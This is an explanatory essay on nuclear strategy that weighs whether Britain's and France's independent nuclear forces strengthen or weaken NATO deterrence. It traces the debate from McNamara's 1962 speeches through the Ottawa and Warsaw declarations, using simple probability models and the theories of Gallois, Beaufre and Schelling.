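# Do Several Independent Nuclear Decision Centres Strengthen or Weaken Deterrence?

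## What McNamara said in 1962 and what NATO declared in 1974

The United States, Britain and France are the three NATO members with nuclear weapons. Each can order the use of its own weapons without the consent of the other two, which makes it a *decision centre*. The United States has by far the largest arsenal and acts as the alliance's *guarantor*, the state that promises to defend the others with nuclear weapons if it has to. Britain and France are *second centres*, meaning additional decision centres in an alliance that already has a guarantor.

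Officials and scholars have argued for more than sixty years over whether second centres of nuclear decision-making make the alliance safer. In June 1962 Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense, called small independent nuclear forces dangerous, expensive, liable to go out of date and not credible. In June 1974 NATO's heads of government, including the American president, signed a declaration that the British and French forces strengthened the alliance's deterrence. The dispute has revived because many allies now doubt America's promise to defend them. In a preface to Hoell (2026), *Second Centers of Nuclear Decisionmaking*, a history of the idea from an American weapons laboratory, Brad Roberts describes a "crisis of extended deterrence" and gives the case for second centres, which is that an adversary facing several nuclear-armed allies might deter one of them but not all.

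### The basic terms

*Deterrence* means persuading an opponent not to attack by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Soviet leaders who held back from attacking New York because they expected to lose Moscow in return were deterred.

*Extended deterrence* is the same threat made on behalf of an ally. The United States told the Soviet Union that it might respond to an invasion of West Germany with nuclear weapons. A government that fires nuclear weapons for an ally risks its own cities to protect another country's, and as Hoell notes, outsiders find such a promise harder to believe than a threat made in self-defence.

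*Counterforce* targeting aims nuclear weapons at the enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear forces. In the 1950s British planners wanted their bombers to threaten the 40 Soviet air bases from which an attack could reach Britain fastest. *Countervalue* targeting aims at cities, industry or centres of government. The list of cities for Britain's minimum deterrent shrank from 40 to 20, and by 1962 to 15. Countries with small arsenals tend to adopt countervalue targeting whatever they would prefer. Britain might have preferred to target Soviet forces, but its weapons were too few and too inaccurate, and it knew too little about where the targets were.

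A *second-strike force* can survive an attack and still retaliate. The standard example is a submarine carrying ballistic missiles, which an enemy cannot destroy without finding it first. British planners worked out in 1978 that they needed at least four boats to keep one always on patrol. In his later "Mutual Deterrence" speech, McNamara based his definition of deterrence on this ability, saying that a country must be able to absorb the full weight of a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's society.

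### From Athens to Ann Arbor

McNamara made his case against small nuclear forces twice in six weeks, first in secret and then in public. He gave the secret speech on 5 May 1962, at a meeting of NATO's foreign and defence ministers in Athens. Ten days earlier McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, had flipped through a draft of a McNamara speech, apparently this one, and thought it "pretty good". Bundy passed it to his colleague Carl Kaysen, who found it very powerful, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, April 25* (1962).

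McNamara gave the public version at the University of Michigan's graduation ceremony in Ann Arbor on Saturday 16 June 1962. The date comes from the Pentagon's press release, a copy of which is in *Arms Control and the Challenge of Peace*, a background file compiled by Dick Kelly (1962). Online copies are less reliable. Atomic Archive dates its text, *"No Cities" Speech by Sec. of Defense McNamara*, to 9 July, and the Air & Space Forces Association's *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (2011) gives 9 June.

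The usual online abridgement, McNamara's *The No-Cities Doctrine* (1962), also omits part of his argument. McNamara told the graduates that three arguments had put the alliance's unity in question, and he rejected all three. One held that a richer Europe needed American protection less. Another held that independent national nuclear forces were enough to protect Europe. The third, which is in the press release but not the abridgement, held that as the United States grew more vulnerable to nuclear attack, it became a less willing partner in Europe's defence and so deterred less. The case for a second centre starts from this worry, and a reader of the abridgement would not know that McNamara had addressed it.

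McNamara proposed a plan for fighting a nuclear war. If the Soviet Union attacked the alliance on a large scale, the United States would aim at Soviet military forces, not civilians, and hold back enough weapons to destroy Soviet society later. Because Soviet leaders would still have their cities to lose, they would have what he called "the strongest imaginable incentive to refrain from striking our own cities". The plan relied on deterrence continuing to work after the war had begun.

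Counterforce also addressed the doubt about American willingness in two ways. First, McNamara said that the United States cared as much about the Soviet weapons that could reach Western Europe as about those that could reach America, so defending Europe and defending the United States became one campaign against one set of targets. Second, a first strike might become more believable. Michael Brower, who taught political economy at MIT, made the argument in a critique that *The New Republic* published that July and Kelly kept in the same file. Brower wrote that neither the Soviets nor the Europeans would believe an American threat to strike first unless the United States could do so without losing its own society to Soviet retaliation, and counterforce offered some hope of that.

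A plan of this kind needs one authority over every weapon. Suppose American missiles are hitting Soviet airfields and sparing Soviet cities, and a second government independently destroys Moscow. Soviet leaders would then have much less to protect and little reason to spare Chicago or Hamburg. McNamara therefore called for *central control*, meaning that one authority should plan and direct all the alliance's nuclear forces. He said that there must not be "competing and conflicting strategies" for nuclear war and that "a general nuclear war target system is indivisible". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, a digest of McNamara's statements, treats a central command that can survive attack as the precondition for any controlled response.

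### The case against small forces

McNamara criticised "relatively weak national nuclear forces with enemy cities as their targets". He made five charges against them in a single paragraph, and some depend on the counterforce plan much more than others.

McNamara began by claiming that a strong opponent has several ways to counter a nuclear force that is small, exposed on the ground or in the air, or inaccurate. Small numbers and exposure are weaknesses under any strategy, since bombers parked on a handful of known airfields are easy to destroy. Inaccuracy is a serious fault mainly in a force meant to hit military targets, as his plan required, because a missile that lands a mile off course will miss a hardened silo but still hit Leningrad.

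McNamara also argued that such a force could provoke an attack. If the Soviet Union came to think its independent use quite likely, he said, the force "would be inviting a pre-emptive first strike against it". Under the plan for central control, Soviet leaders could hope to keep a war limited by dealing with Washington. A second government able to destroy Moscow on its own authority could end that arrangement at any moment, which would give the Soviet Union a reason to destroy its weapons early. This argument assumes that the Soviet Union could destroy the force. A few paragraphs later, McNamara himself praised the American Polaris submarine for its "specially invulnerable nature" and thought it ideal as a strategic reserve. Six months afterwards, Kennedy agreed to sell Polaris missiles to Britain.

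This charge is somewhat at odds with McNamara's conclusion that small forces lack credibility, because an adversary would not rush to destroy a force it did not expect to be used. His argument is best read as a dilemma. A small force deters nothing if the adversary does not believe it would be used independently, and it invites attack if the adversary does. The dilemma holds for bombers on airfields but much less well for a submarine at sea, because belief in its independent use deters the adversary without giving it a target.

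Using a small force against the cities of a major nuclear power, McNamara continued, would be "tantamount to suicide". His plan kept attacks on cities as a last resort, and the threat was useful only as long as nobody carried it out. A government with a handful of inaccurate weapons could threaten nothing but cities. It would have to begin with the attack that the United States was saving for the end, and it would lose its own cities in return. This prediction is hard to fault, but it proves less against second centres in particular than McNamara wanted, because an American president who fired at Soviet cities would face the same reply. The two cases differ only if the United States could fire at other targets first and keep the exchange limited, as the plan intended.

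A small power could instead aim at military targets, but McNamara expected this to have "a negligible effect on the outcome of the conflict". In his article, Brower wrote that counterforce took at least two or three missiles for each known Soviet missile site or air base. At that rate, a force of 60 missiles could deal with 20 to 30 bases, a marginal addition to an American campaign against all of them. None of McNamara's charges depends more on the plan, because a British or French contribution is negligible in comparison with an American strike. A second centre exists for the contingency in which the United States stays out, and then there is no American strike to compare it with. The small force would still not win the war by hitting airfields, but its owner would be concerned with whether the prospect of the strike had kept the Soviet Union from attacking.

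McNamara's last objection was that an additional national force "encourages the proliferation of nuclear power with all its attendant dangers". This argument doesn't depend on a counterforce plan, only on the belief that governments copy one another. Kennedy held that belief. In March 1963 he thought that the four nuclear powers might become ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. The counterforce plan does make proliferation more dangerous, since each new nuclear power could break the restraint on attacking cities. The objection to an "additional" force also applies more to France than to Britain, which already had a bomber force in 1962. France had tested a device in 1960 but did not have an operational force until 1964.

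McNamara concluded that limited nuclear capabilities, "operating independently", were "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". The qualification about independence matters because the verdict covered a French force outside any joint plan with the Americans, but might not cover a British force committed to one. On expense, he did little more than draw a contrast with America's own nuclear spending, saying there was "no substitute" for what it bought. The record on how far small forces became obsolete is mixed.

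The speech caused an uproar, partly because people feared that talk of limited nuclear war would make nuclear use more likely. McNamara soon played down the idea of sparing cities and turned to "assured destruction", the ability to wreck the attacker's society after absorbing its first blow, as the Air & Space Forces Association recounts, although the Pentagon went on planning for less than all-out war. Once the guarantor's own deterrent rests on the threat to destroy a society in retaliation, an ally's small, survivable force aimed at cities does much the same thing on a smaller scale. Such a force may still be too small, but McNamara's objection that it follows the wrong strategy mostly no longer holds.

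### One missing word

In his secret Athens statement, McNamara told the ministers that weak independent forces were expensive, prone to obsolescence and lacking in credibility. His summary at Ann Arbor was almost identical, except that he also called such forces dangerous.

The difference between the two speeches may not mean much, since speechwriters add words and a graduation address rewards a stronger line than a closed session with British and French ministers in the room. It is still useful because the four adjectives make two separate complaints. A force that is expensive, soon outdated and not believable wastes its owner's money, and an ally could reasonably be unconcerned, whereas a dangerous force makes war more likely for everyone in the alliance, including members who never voted for it. Someone can hold either view without the other, but people on both sides of the later debate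 often treat them as one.

The public communiqué from the Athens meeting treated Britain's strategic forces more favourably than McNamara's reasoning would suggest. The text, reprinted in NATO's archive volume *Nuclear Planning Group*, records "firm assurances" from the British and American governments that their strategic forces would continue to defend the alliance against threats too great for the forces already committed to NATO. McNamara and his colleagues all endorsed this text, which placed British strategic forces beside American ones in the common defence, in the same week that he told them weak national forces could not deter. The communiqué does not mention France's force, which did not yet exist.

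### What the Ottawa Declaration says

Twelve years later the allies went further. Their foreign ministers approved the Declaration on Atlantic Relations in Ottawa on 19 June 1974, and the heads of government signed it in Brussels on 26 June. Paragraph 6 of NATO's declaration (1974) contains the passage on the British and French forces, which is shorter and less direct than its reputation suggests.

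The paragraph's main statement is that the European members "undertake to make the necessary contribution" to the common defence. A subordinate clause mentions that they supply three-quarters of the alliance's conventional strength in Europe, and that two of them possess nuclear forces "capable of playing a deterrent role of their own" and contributing to "the overall strengthening of the deterrence of the Alliance". The paragraph does not name Britain or France, and it lists their nuclear forces alongside conventional ones as evidence that Europe was contributing its share.

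Even so, "of their own" is a concession. McNamara had denied that forces operating independently could deter, and here the United States agreed in writing that two such forces could. "Capable of playing" is more cautious, since it leaves open whether the Soviet Union took any notice of them. Paragraphs 4 and 5 limit the concession further. Paragraph 4 says that the United States and the Soviet Union had reached "near equilibrium" in strategic strength, which gave the alliance's defence problems in Europe "a different and more distinct character". Paragraph 5 calls the contribution of American nuclear forces and North American troops "indispensable", and nobody in Ottawa was proposing that the European forces replace the American guarantee.

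In the 1974 Ottawa declaration, the allies endorsed a claim about capability. They did not explain how two small forces add to the deterrence that a very large one already supplies. The declaration contains nothing about uncertainty, or about an attacker having to predict several governments instead of one, although later writers often cite it as the moment when NATO adopted that argument.

NATO's 1974 declaration does not address McNamara's points about cost, obsolescence, pre-emption or the spread of nuclear weapons. It directly contradicts him only on credibility, and the British and French forces had changed by then. McNamara was criticising bombers and plans for bombers. Britain's first Polaris submarine became operational in 1968 and France's first missile submarine in 1971, so by 1974 both countries had weapons that the Soviet Union could not count on destroying in a first strike.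 American interests had also changed, for reasons recorded in the allied archives. McNamara could therefore have been largely right about the forces of 1962, and NATO right about those of 1974.

### The wording of 2016

Britain published the missing argument before the alliance did. A 1980 Ministry of Defence paper, quoted by Hoell, said the British force served the purpose of "providing a second centre of decisionmaking within the Alliance". The paper thus justified the force by its independence, which McNamara had considered the source of the problem. The force had to be visibly able to pose "a massive threat on its own", so it could not depend on American assent or on American weapons to distract the Soviet defences. The aim was to convince Soviet leaders that even if the United States held back at some critical point, Britain could still do enough damage to make aggression not worthwhile.

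NATO took another thirty-six years to say something similar. Its summit declarations after 1974 kept to language close to Ottawa's. According to Hoell, the allies first wrote explicitly of "separate centers of decisionmaking" in the communiqué of the July 2016 Warsaw summit, where they said these centres contribute to deterrence "by complicating the calculations of potential adversaries". NATO repeated this wording in its 2022 Strategic Concept, which sets out the alliance's overall strategy.

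The Warsaw wording makes a different claim from the Ottawa wording, and one more open to challenge. Engineers and planners can largely settle whether a force can play a deterrent role by looking at submarines, warheads and missile defences. The *complication effect*, the claim that an attacker grows more cautious when it must predict several governments instead of one, depends on how an adversary plans, and NATO's members cannot make it true by asserting it. If Soviet or Russian planners regarded the British force as an extension of the American one, they had one government to predict and the effect was absent, however independent the British chain of command was.

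### A question that evidence can answer

McNamara's 1962 remarks and NATO's statements at Ottawa and Warsaw partly address different questions, because "strengthens deterrence" is too vague. The claim becomes testable once it specifies whose deterrence is strengthened, against what attack, and at what added risk of war.

A French nuclear force might protect France well but do nothing for West Germany. That would justify France's decision to build it, but it would not support NATO's claim at Ottawa, which was about the alliance as a whole.

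Whether a second centre adds to deterrence depends just as much on the kind of attack. McNamara thought that American strength had made a surprise nuclear attack irrational for any enemy, and he wanted better conventional forces for smaller conflicts in which a nuclear reply would be inappropriate or not believable. If he was right on both points, a second centre could add to deterrence only against threats between these extremes, such as a large conventional invasion or a nuclear threat against Europe alone, where an adversary might hope that Washington would hesitate.

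A small nuclear force could add risk in several ways. It may tempt an adversary to strike it first. It may act as a *trigger*, meaning that a smaller ally uses it and draws the guarantor into a nuclear war. It may also encourage other countries to build their own. The fair comparison throughout is with the same alliance and guarantor without the extra decision centre. A second centre could deter some attacks that the United States alone would not have deterred and still leave the alliance worse off, if it raised the chance of nuclear war by more than it lowered the chance of invasion.

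## Theory: how a second decision-maker can add to deterrence

Hoell distinguishes four ways in which a second centre could add to deterrence, including the complication effect that NATO's Warsaw wording relies on. For each, he says what historical evidence a researcher should find if the effect is real. The distinction matters because some of these effects would protect the whole alliance and others mainly the country that owns the weapons.

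### Four claims

The complication effect is that an attacker must predict the decisions of more than one government. London and Paris have their own views of the threat, tolerance for risk and timetables, so a planner in Moscow who is fairly sure that Washington will hold back still has to worry about two other governments. If planners do worry, their war plans, exercises and deployments should allow for a British or French strike without an American one. The effect depends on whether they see the allied force as independent, and Britain's arrangements offer evidence both ways. Gower, a retired rear admiral who was once the defence ministry's senior official for Britain's nuclear command system, explains in *United Kingdom* (2019) that only the prime minister can order a launch and that the submarines carry no locks that need a code from outside. But Britain draws its missiles from a shared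 pool in the US state of Georgia and returns them there for maintenance.

The survivability effect makes a disarming first strike harder, because the strike has to succeed against several forces. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of two forces, in independent attempts, has only an 81 per cent chance of destroying both. Hoell would expect such an attacker to set aside more warheads and intelligence effort for each additional centre, and to think a complete first strike less feasible. This effect also depends on the attacker's beliefs, since a surviving submarine does little to deter someone who is sure it will never fire alone. Britain tries to keep attackers unsure whether its submarines would retaliate even if its government were destroyed. Each new prime minister writes a letter to every submarine commander with orders for that event, and nobody else knows what it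 says. Gower argues that an adversary therefore cannot rule out an order to retaliate, whatever the prime minister actually wrote.

An ally with its own weapons can also target whatever threatens it most, including bases that the United States would give low priority or prefer not to strike. Hoell calls this the regional targeting effect. The evidence for it would be allied target lists that differ noticeably from the American one, and allied governments willing to act on them while the United States hesitates. Even if an adversary accepts that the ally fully controls its weapons, it may doubt that the ally would use them this way in a crisis, when firing alone could break up the alliance.

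The hedging effect is insurance against abandonment. An ally with its own force should worry less about American promises, and the United States should feel less pressure to prove its loyalty with expensive or provocative gestures. The force mainly protects the ally that owns it, and even that protection may be small, because a force designed on the assumption of American support can lack the weapons, targeting options and survivability to manage without it. Unlike the other effects, hedging can reassure an ally without influencing an adversary at all.

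### A simple model

A short calculation shows when an extra decision centre matters. Suppose the attacker thinks that centre *i* will retaliate with probability pᵢ, whatever the other centres do. The attack goes unanswered only if every centre holds back, so the probability that at least one of them retaliates is

D = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose also that the attacker gains G if nobody answers, loses L if somebody does, and gains or loses nothing by not attacking. An attack is then worth (1 − D)G − DL on average. This is negative, and a calculating attacker stays at home, when

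D > G / (G + L)

If an attacker believes a guarantor will retaliate with probability 0.9, adding two allies at 0.1 each raises D from 0.9 to 0.919. If the attacker rates the guarantor at only 0.1, adding the same two allies raises D from 0.1 to 0.271. When the prize is worth 1 and retaliation would inflict a loss of 4, the threshold is 0.2. The allies therefore don't affect the decision to attack in the first case, where D was already far above the threshold, but they make the attack not worthwhile in the second by raising D past it.

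A new centre with probability p raises D by (1 − D)p. It can reduce only the doubt that the existing centres leave, so the same two allies add nine times as much in the second case as in the first. This partly explains why reasonable people have long disagreed about second centres. Someone who thinks the American guarantee is solid will conclude that a second centre adds almost nothing, while someone who thinks the guarantee is shaky will conclude that a second centre provides most of Europe's protection. Freedman describes how the debate shifted towards the latter view in early 2025, when doubts about American backing for a European force in Ukraine led people to ask whether Britain and France could provide a substitute nuclear shield.

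The result in the second case is fairly fragile. With one ally instead of two, D reaches only 0.19 and attacking is still worthwhile. The probabilities are also the attacker's guesses, which nobody can measure. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, concluded that because such estimates are subjective, making a threat work is an art outside the scope of logic. The model is useful for showing the direction of the effects and what the claim depends on.

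### If the allies would fire only when the guarantor does

The result in the example depends mainly on the condition "whatever the other centres do". If Britain and France would fire only if the United States fired too, the attacker would face retaliation in exactly the same cases as with the American arsenal alone. D would go back to 0.1, and the two extra arsenals would add nothing, even though each is under its own government.

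Cases in between depend on a single number, the probability that at least one ally fires *given that the guarantor has held back*. Call it c. If the guarantor's own probability is p, then

D = p + (1 − p)c

If the two allies decide independently, each with a probability of 0.1, c is 0.19, which gives the earlier figure of 0.271. If they only follow the guarantor, c is zero. In the example, the attack stops being worthwhile once c exceeds about 0.11, so the allies can be somewhat reluctant to act alone and still deter it, but not very reluctant.

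One might expect c to be low because the governments share much of their intelligence and fear the same retaliation. If the prospect of losing New York deters an American president from firing, the prospect of losing London should deter a British prime minister even more, because Britain is smaller and easier to destroy. But an invasion of Europe also threatens Britain and France more directly than it threatens America, and an ally might even fire because Washington had not. Which consideration matters more probably depends on whose territory is under attack.

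Command arrangements also affect c, as de Gaulle recognised. The United States offered France the Polaris missile on the terms it had given Britain, under which France would have assigned its missiles to a joint NATO force but kept the right to withdraw them in an emergency. De Gaulle refused in January 1963. In a statement that Hoell reprints, he asked how France could take its weapons back in practice "during the unheard of moments of the atomic apocalypse". He expected a joint force to create so many connections and obligations that removing one part might paralyse the force just when it had to act. A right of withdrawal would have given France formal independence, but an attacker cares how likely France would be to use that right.

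### Proportional deterrence

So far, retaliation in the model does the attacker the same damage whoever carries it out, which overstates what small forces can do. French strategists addressed this problem with *proportional deterrence*, the theory that a weaker state can deter a stronger one by threatening damage greater than the value of conquering it. They reasoned that France did not need to match the Soviet arsenal, because conquering France was worth much less than conquering the United States. French doctrine became known as "weak to strong", and according to CVCE, a European history archive, it called for neither parity nor superiority.

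Its best-known theorist was Pierre Gallois, an air force general. As a colonel in 1953 and 1954, he worked at NATO headquarters on plans for rapid and massive nuclear use against a larger conventional army. The American general Lauris Norstad then encouraged him to take the new strategy to French politicians, according to Le Rubicon's *Defense europeenne vers la fin dune dissuasion francaise chimiquement pure* (2024).

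Gallois (1962) observes in *Conséquences stratégiques et politiques de l'existence d'armes de destruction massive* that rulers in older wars usually kept some relation between what they risked and what they wanted. A king who lost might give up a province or pay a tribute, and some eighteenth-century wars brought large profits for small losses. Nuclear weapons destroyed that relation. Gallois cites an American civil defence exercise in which 263 warheads would have killed more than 50 million people at the outset and destroyed three-quarters of the housing, and he cannot think of a dispute worth that much. For an aggressor, he argues, there is little difference between the 300 missiles needed to destroy China's large cities and the five or six that would do comparable harm to Switzerland. By the same reasoning, a few weapons give small states the "privilege" of being able to defend themselves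 against great ones.

In the model, the probability of retaliation needed to deter an attacker depends on the ratio of prize to punishment. An attacker who would gain 1 and lose 4 gives up only if it thinks that probability is above 0.2. If the prize falls to 0.25 and the punishment to 1, the threshold is still 0.2. British officials reasoned in much the same way in a secret 1978 study, which concluded that the superpowers' requirements against each other were no guide to Britain's.

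Gallois's argument also requires the small state to be willing to fire. His formula for deterrence, quoted in a sceptical Kirkus Reviews notice of his book, multiplies the value of the weapons by the threatened nation's intention to use them, so even a superb force deters nobody if the state has no will to use it. The force must also survive, but Gallois worried little about this. He thought that an attacker would not risk a strike even with a high probability of destroying the weapons in advance, because one mistake would be ruinous. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter named him among those who treated the nuclear balance as automatic. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter's 1959 essay, republished by Air & Space Forces Magazine, insists that the requirements for deterrence are stringent. Missile submarines later met much of Wohlstetter's objection.

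The bigger difficulty for NATO is that proportional deterrence protects the owner of the weapons. If the Soviet Union stood to gain West Germany, or all of Western Europe, the prize was larger but the French arsenal was the same size. In the example of the doubted guarantor with two allies, suppose an American strike inflicts a loss of 4 on the attacker and an allied strike a loss of only 1. The attacker gains 1 if nobody retaliates, which has probability 0.729. The Americans retaliate with probability 0.1, and the allies retaliate without them with probability 0.171. The attacker's average gain is then 0.158, so it attacks. To deter it, an allied strike would have to inflict a loss of about 1.9, nearly half that of an American strike. Two small forces can therefore raise the chance of retaliation past the original threshold and still fail to deter, because their retaliation does too little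 damage relative to what the attacker stands to gain.

Gallois thought nuclear weapons had made traditional alliances obsolete, leaving countries to choose between neutrality, isolation and full integration under one political authority. He also saw it as a benefit of the nuclear age that countries would stop joining each other's wars. His theory strongly supports a French bomb but offers little support for the Ottawa declaration, because it predicts that France, too, would stay out of a war over another country's territory. De Gaulle also thought in national terms, saying in 1959 that "the defense of France must be French."

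Gallois also argued in his article that if two of three nuclear powers fought, the third would gain the advantage, so China's acquisition of the bomb might make the great powers more stable. The same logic helps the alliance when an attacker's main rival stays out of the war. After even a limited British strike, the Soviet Union would have faced an undamaged United States. In 1980 the British government used this as a practical measure of how much damage its force needed to threaten. The attacker's loss from a small strike is therefore greater than the destruction itself.

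### Beaufre's third partner

André Beaufre, another of the generals who shaped French doctrine, came closer to a theory of second decision centres inside an alliance. The Czechoslovak officer Ján Zvada sets out Beaufre's argument, with quotations and page numbers, in *Odstrašování a strategie* (1967), a hostile review of Beaufre's book *Deterrence and Strategy*.

Beaufre began with two superpowers that can each absorb a first strike and still destroy the other, so neither can sensibly strike first. But if nobody fears a first strike, he wrote, nuclear deterrence ceases to exist. The weapons no longer deter anyone from starting a conventional war, which either side may hope to win. Deterring such a war requires some remaining chance that it will turn nuclear, so Beaufre concluded that a measure of nuclear instability had to be restored.

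In Zvada's summary, Beaufre held that a third nuclear power inside one of the alliances matters far more strategically than militarily, because its presence makes the opponent much less certain about the results of any military or political move. This uncertainty is stabilising in that a slightly less predictable nuclear balance makes conventional war less attractive. Beaufre also thought that a fairly small force was enough, and that deterrence began to work when the two sides' retaliatory forces stood at about 15 to 90.

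Beaufre recommended that the third partner keep full control of its forces, because a powerful ally will turn neutral when the two countries' interests diverge. But it should always handle those forces as part of the alliance's larger whole. He expected that interests vital to the weak ally but secondary to the strong one would then become vital to both. In the model, the second centre would raise the guarantor's probability as well as adding its own. If two independent allies at 0.1 also raised the guarantor from 0.1 to 0.2, D would reach 0.352 instead of 0.271. The ways a small ally could commit a large one are more troubling, because they include using its own nuclear weapons to trigger the large ally's.

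French critics doubted that an alliance could stay both decentralised and coordinated. Pierre Hassner thought it would either fall apart or merge completely. Raymond Aron agreed, though he allowed that large nations might keep a common nuclear strategy for a while without political unity. Britain, France and the United States have since managed something like this for decades, which counts against Hassner's prediction. Aron's stronger objection was that the United States protected France whether or not France had a bomb, so the French force had only political value. This is the 0.919 case, in which someone who already believes in the guarantor sees little value in the third partner.

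The argument from uncertainty also sets no obvious limit on the number of decision centres. If a third makes an opponent more careful, so should a tenth. Beaufre did not go that far. He was prepared to see nuclear weapons in Switzerland, Sweden or the Netherlands, but he thought it very dangerous if everyone could get them, and he reserved them for "reasonable" powers. Zvada mocked him for admitting France and then excluding everybody else. The criticism is fair, because the exclusion depends on judging which governments are sane, and the theory of uncertainty offers no basis for that judgement.

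### How small a chance is enough

Denis Healey, a former British defence minister, is usually cited for the view that deterrence needs very little credibility. He said that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Soviet Union, but that reassuring the allies took 95 per cent. Santoro and Glosserman (2016) quote the remark in *Healey is Wrong* to dispute that it still holds. In the model, a threshold of 5 per cent means that the attacker expects its losses from retaliation to be at least nineteen times its possible gains.

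Healey's remark, which advocates of second centres like to quote, supports their case less than it first appears to. If a 5 per cent chance of retaliation deters Moscow, an American guarantee with 10 per cent credibility is already sufficient and the extra forces are unnecessary. They would matter only if the guarantee's credibility fell below 5 per cent. For instance, if the guarantor and two allies each had an independent 2 per cent chance of retaliating, the guarantor alone would fall short, but the chance that at least one of the three retaliated would be 5.9 per cent, which is enough. Healey's 95 per cent figure is a better argument for a national force and supports the hedging effect, because an ally that wants that much certainty will never get it from another government but may come closer by owning the weapons.

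Even a 2 per cent probability of retaliation needs explaining, because a government that would be committing suicide by retaliating might be expected to refuse every time. Thomas Schelling (1980) offered an explanation in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, which he called the threat that leaves something to chance. The threatener takes part in a process that might end in general war, rather than promising to start one, and the final decision is partly out of its hands. Schelling compared this to two people in a rowing boat. Nobody believes a man who says he'll drown them both unless the other rows, but if he starts rocking the boat, the other has a reason to row because it might tip over.

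Schelling applied the idea to a hypothetical small European nuclear power. The country orders the Russians out of Hungary and threatens them with terrible damage, but they ignore it because it has no convincing way to commit itself to something so suicidal. It then sends one missile a day over the Soviet Union, each carrying a nuclear weapon and a random device that sets it off somewhere over Russia unless the defences shoot it down. Schelling was not recommending this, but the example shows that a country can make a threat believable by creating a risk of nuclear damage, even if nobody believes it would deliberately choose to inflict that damage.

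A second centre can create such risk for the whole alliance. Schelling listed "third-party influence" as a source of uncertainty, along with accidents and imperfect decision-making, and he included adopting "headstrong allies" among the moves that make a limited war look harder to control. Washington can truthfully tell Moscow that it does not know what Paris will do. McNamara considered this uncertainty intolerable because his plan required a war to remain controllable after it began. Schelling thought the same uncertainty could help deter an attacker, who would fear beforehand that the war might become uncontrollable.

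Schelling's argument requires that the risk depend on what the adversary does, rising when it attacks and falling when it withdraws. An ally that might launch its missiles by mistake at any time gives Moscow no reason to hold back, because that danger is the same whether or not Moscow attacks.

### Attackers who like a gamble

One objection is that uncertainty can encourage an attack as well as deter it. Three unpredictable governments may restrain a cautious leader, but a gambler may see a chance that none of them will act. Frank Zagare, in *Tri-polar Deterrence*, counts attacks on a state's allies among the hardest to deter, and suggests that uncertainty about how much resistance to expect may help such conflicts escalate.

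The model can also represent leaders who are more willing to take risks. Suppose a leader gives losses only half their real weight, so that retaliation counts as a loss of 2 instead of 4. The threshold for D rises from 0.2 to 0.33, and two allies beside a doubted guarantor, which together give a D of 0.271, no longer prevent the attack. A leader who expects to lose power by doing nothing is even harder to deter. If he counts not attacking as a loss of 1, deterring him in the original example requires D to exceed 0.4. The two allies would not deter either leader, but a lone guarantor at 0.1 would also fail, and by a wider margin. Adding a centre cannot lower D as long as the guarantor's own probability of retaliating stays the same. If a leader assumes that Britain and France will do nothing, D is the same as it would be without them.

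Some leaders may respond more to the likelihood of retaliation than to its scale. C. Anthony Pfaff suggests this in presenting Echevarria's *Weaponizing Risk* (2025), writing that autocratic regimes can bear high costs and pay more attention to the probability of failure. If so, adding another government that might retaliate would deter such leaders more than giving extra warheads to a government that already might. The inference is loose, since an autocrat could expect nuclear retaliation and still expect to succeed in keeping the territory.

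Schelling thought that threatening a risk of war was particularly prudent when one might have misjudged the opponent's determination. If a threat of certain war fails, the threatener must either fight or back down. If a threat carrying a one-in-twenty chance of war fails, the threatener still has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding war. He accepted the drawback that reducing the threatener's risk also reduces the attacker's.

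The objection is serious when uncertainty replaces a commitment instead of supplementing it. If the attacker puts the probability of American retaliation at 0.3, and the United States then decides that allies with their own weapons can look after themselves, that probability might fall to 0.1. With two allies also at 0.1 each, D is 0.271, lower than the 0.3 that the United States provided alone. Three decision centres can therefore deter less than one if the allies' weapons give the guarantor a reason to reduce its commitment, whereas Beaufre expected additional centres to draw the guarantor into a conflict.

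## Theory: how a second decision-maker can add to the danger

A second centre makes retaliation after an attack more likely, but it also makes it more likely that somebody will fire by mistake, too early, or at a target that the other allies wanted to spare. The American strategist Herman Kahn (1962) drew up one of the best-known early lists of such dangers in *Some Problems in the Near Future*. Its ten entries range from a nuclear "shot across the bow" in a quarrel over fishing rights to gangsters with bombs.

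Kahn was mostly thinking of a world in which many small nuclear powers threatened one another, so part of his list has little to do with Britain and France inside NATO. But several of his dangers also apply to an alliance, including accidental war, pressure to strike first, staged incidents and wars that a third party starts.

### Accidents and mistaken launches

A false radar warning, an officer firing without orders or a misunderstood order can each cause a wrongful launch. Kahn expected the danger to grow with the number of nuclear powers, because there would be more weapons and more organisations in charge of them, some badly trained or undisciplined. According to *Nuclear Proliferation*, a mid-1960s essay in Time, smaller nations, including France, knew little or nothing about the costly fail-safe systems the major powers had developed.

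Suppose each centre has the same yearly chance *q* of a wrongful launch, independently of the others. The probability of at least one wrongful launch among *n* centres over *t* years is

R = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿᵗ

If *q* is 0.1 per cent, the risk over 50 years is 4.9 per cent with one centre, 9.5 per cent with two and 13.9 per cent with three. The risk rises almost in proportion to the number of centres.

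The figure of 0.1 per cent is an assumption, and the historical record is too short to narrow it much. No government has ever launched a nuclear attack by mistake, but the nine nuclear-armed states have had their weapons for a combined total of only about 500 years. Even at a rate of 0.6 per cent a year, six times the assumed one, there would be about a one in twenty chance of 500 years without a wrongful launch. The true rate could also be far below 0.1 per cent. Past false alarms are ambiguous evidence, a problem that a Hudson Institute study of launch decisions describes using the political scientist Scott Sagan's phrase "the catch 22 of close calls". An officer who catches a false alarm in time has shown that the safeguards work, but also how much depended on them.

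Assuming that every centre carries equal risk probably overstates the danger from Britain and France. The United States and Russia keep some missiles ready to launch before an incoming attack lands, which leaves only minutes to check a warning. A government with a submarine hidden at sea can wait to see whether any warheads explode before deciding how to respond. However, British submarines can launch without a code from outside, which helps make retaliation believable but also removes one barrier to an unauthorised launch.

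A guarantor can reduce the risk by sharing its safety technology. In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan suggested this for new nuclear states, including help with secure storage, safer warhead designs and personnel screening. He opposed sharing anything that would make the weapons readier to use, and he warned that a broad safety programme could backfire if it made the new owners overconfident.

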